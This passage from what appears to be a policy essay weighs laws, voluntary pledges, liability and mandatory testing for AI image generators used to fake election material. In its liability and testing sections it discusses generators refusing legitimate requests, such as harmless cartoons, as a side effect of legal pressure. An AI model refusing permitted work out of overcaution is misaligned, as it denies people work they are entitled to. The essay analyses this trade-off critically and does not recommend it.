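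The Supreme Court suggested in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A law against knowingly publishing a false election date would therefore have a much better chance of being upheld than one against unflattering fakes of candidates. States can also use older laws on fraud, defamation and impersonation, as the FCC used an existing law on false caller ID against Steve Kramer.

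Section 230 may also protect AI developers less than it protects social networks, because it covers content that someone else provides, and an image generator at least helps to create the picture it returns. Courts haven't settled the question. A user who describes a scene in detail has supplied much of the content, but a tool contributes content of its own when it adds a government seal nobody requested, as tools did in the Brennan Center's tests.

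Even a duty to publish information can conflict with the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social networks report how they defined and handled categories such as disinformation. A law requiring developers to report measured results, such as how often a generator produced a false polling notice in a standard test, seems easier to defend than one requiring them to explain their views on contested speech.

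### Can secure by design work as a voluntary norm?

Companies have good reasons to prevent election abuse even when no law requires it. Hostile users bring in little money, a widely seen fake can embarrass the company whose tool made it, and visible effort may persuade legislators not to regulate the industry. Voluntary measures are also quick. OpenAI could start rendering scenes of election fraud as cartoons without waiting for a hearing or a court case.

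But the same freedom lets a company drop a safeguard, and competition gives it a reason to. If one image generator blocks pictures of politicians, its users can switch to another, and the company will notice the cancelled subscriptions long before any benefit to voters. A common rule reduces this disadvantage by holding competitors to the same standard, though users can still turn to open-weight models.

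Political pressure makes some safeguards harder to keep than others. Conservatives already accuse AI companies of bias, and people on the losing side of an election may see a refusal to generate images of ballot fraud as an attempt to hide it. The easiest way for a company to answer requests like Lawler and Gottheimer's is with measures that take no side, such as watermarks and links to election offices. Refusals are riskier because someone has to decide what counts as deceptive. This may help explain why companies' election plans emphasize provenance so much, even though it does little against a careful operation.

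At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another pledge at the White House, based on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Mills notes that no federal law requires the companies to act on the findings. If the auditors also tested election safeguards, the outside audits would still improve on the Munich accord, whose reviewers had only the companies' own accounts.

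### Liability or mandatory testing?

The basic reason to hold developers liable is that they don't otherwise bear the harm their tools help cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that checking every finished image costs a company $2 million a year and prevents fakes that would do $5 million of harm to election workers and others. The check is worth having, but a company that pays for none of the harm saves $2 million by leaving it out. If courts made the company pay for more than 40% of the harm (2 ÷ 5), it would save money by running the check.

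Election harms rarely have a clear monetary value. An election worker who has to move house after a fake video can show a court the cost, but a voter who went to the wrong polling station would receive almost nothing in damages, even though the loss matters. It is also hard to show that a particular tool caused the harm, since the deceiver chose to lie, other people spread the lie, and a different tool might have made the same picture.

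The strongest objection to holding companies liable is that they would block too much. A company could be sued for allowing a fake but almost never for refusing a cartoon, so its lawyers would advise refusing both. Large companies could afford the insurance, but small ones might leave the market. Publishers of open-weight models would face claims over copies they can't correct.

A narrower rule would avoid much of this. Legislators could make developers liable only for false information about voting procedures and the impersonation of election officials, and only when they had ignored a known weakness or skipped reasonable tests. Developers that tested properly and fixed what they found would have a defence. This would reward secure-by-design work without letting courts judge political opinions.

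Mandatory testing takes place before anyone is harmed. A law could require large developers to run a standard set of election requests before each major release, then publish how many harmful ones succeeded and how many legitimate ones the product refused.

As with InfoOps Bench, the prompts would have to change often. Deciding who writes them is harder. If a government agency chose the prompts, an administration could count criticism of itself as misinformation and use the results to pressure companies. An independent body with members from rival parties would be safer, particularly if it tested only for false voting information, forged official documents and impersonation, and used prompts favouring each side in every category.

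Requiring developers to test their generators and publish the results seems a better first step than broad liability. Buyers, journalists and legislators could then compare companies that currently describe their safeguards in different terms or not at all, and courts wouldn't have to put a value on the harm done to a misled voter. The tests wouldn't need a pass mark at first, since nobody yet knows what failure rate a good generator can achieve without refusing too many legitimate requests. Several years of comparable results would give legislators a basis for setting one.
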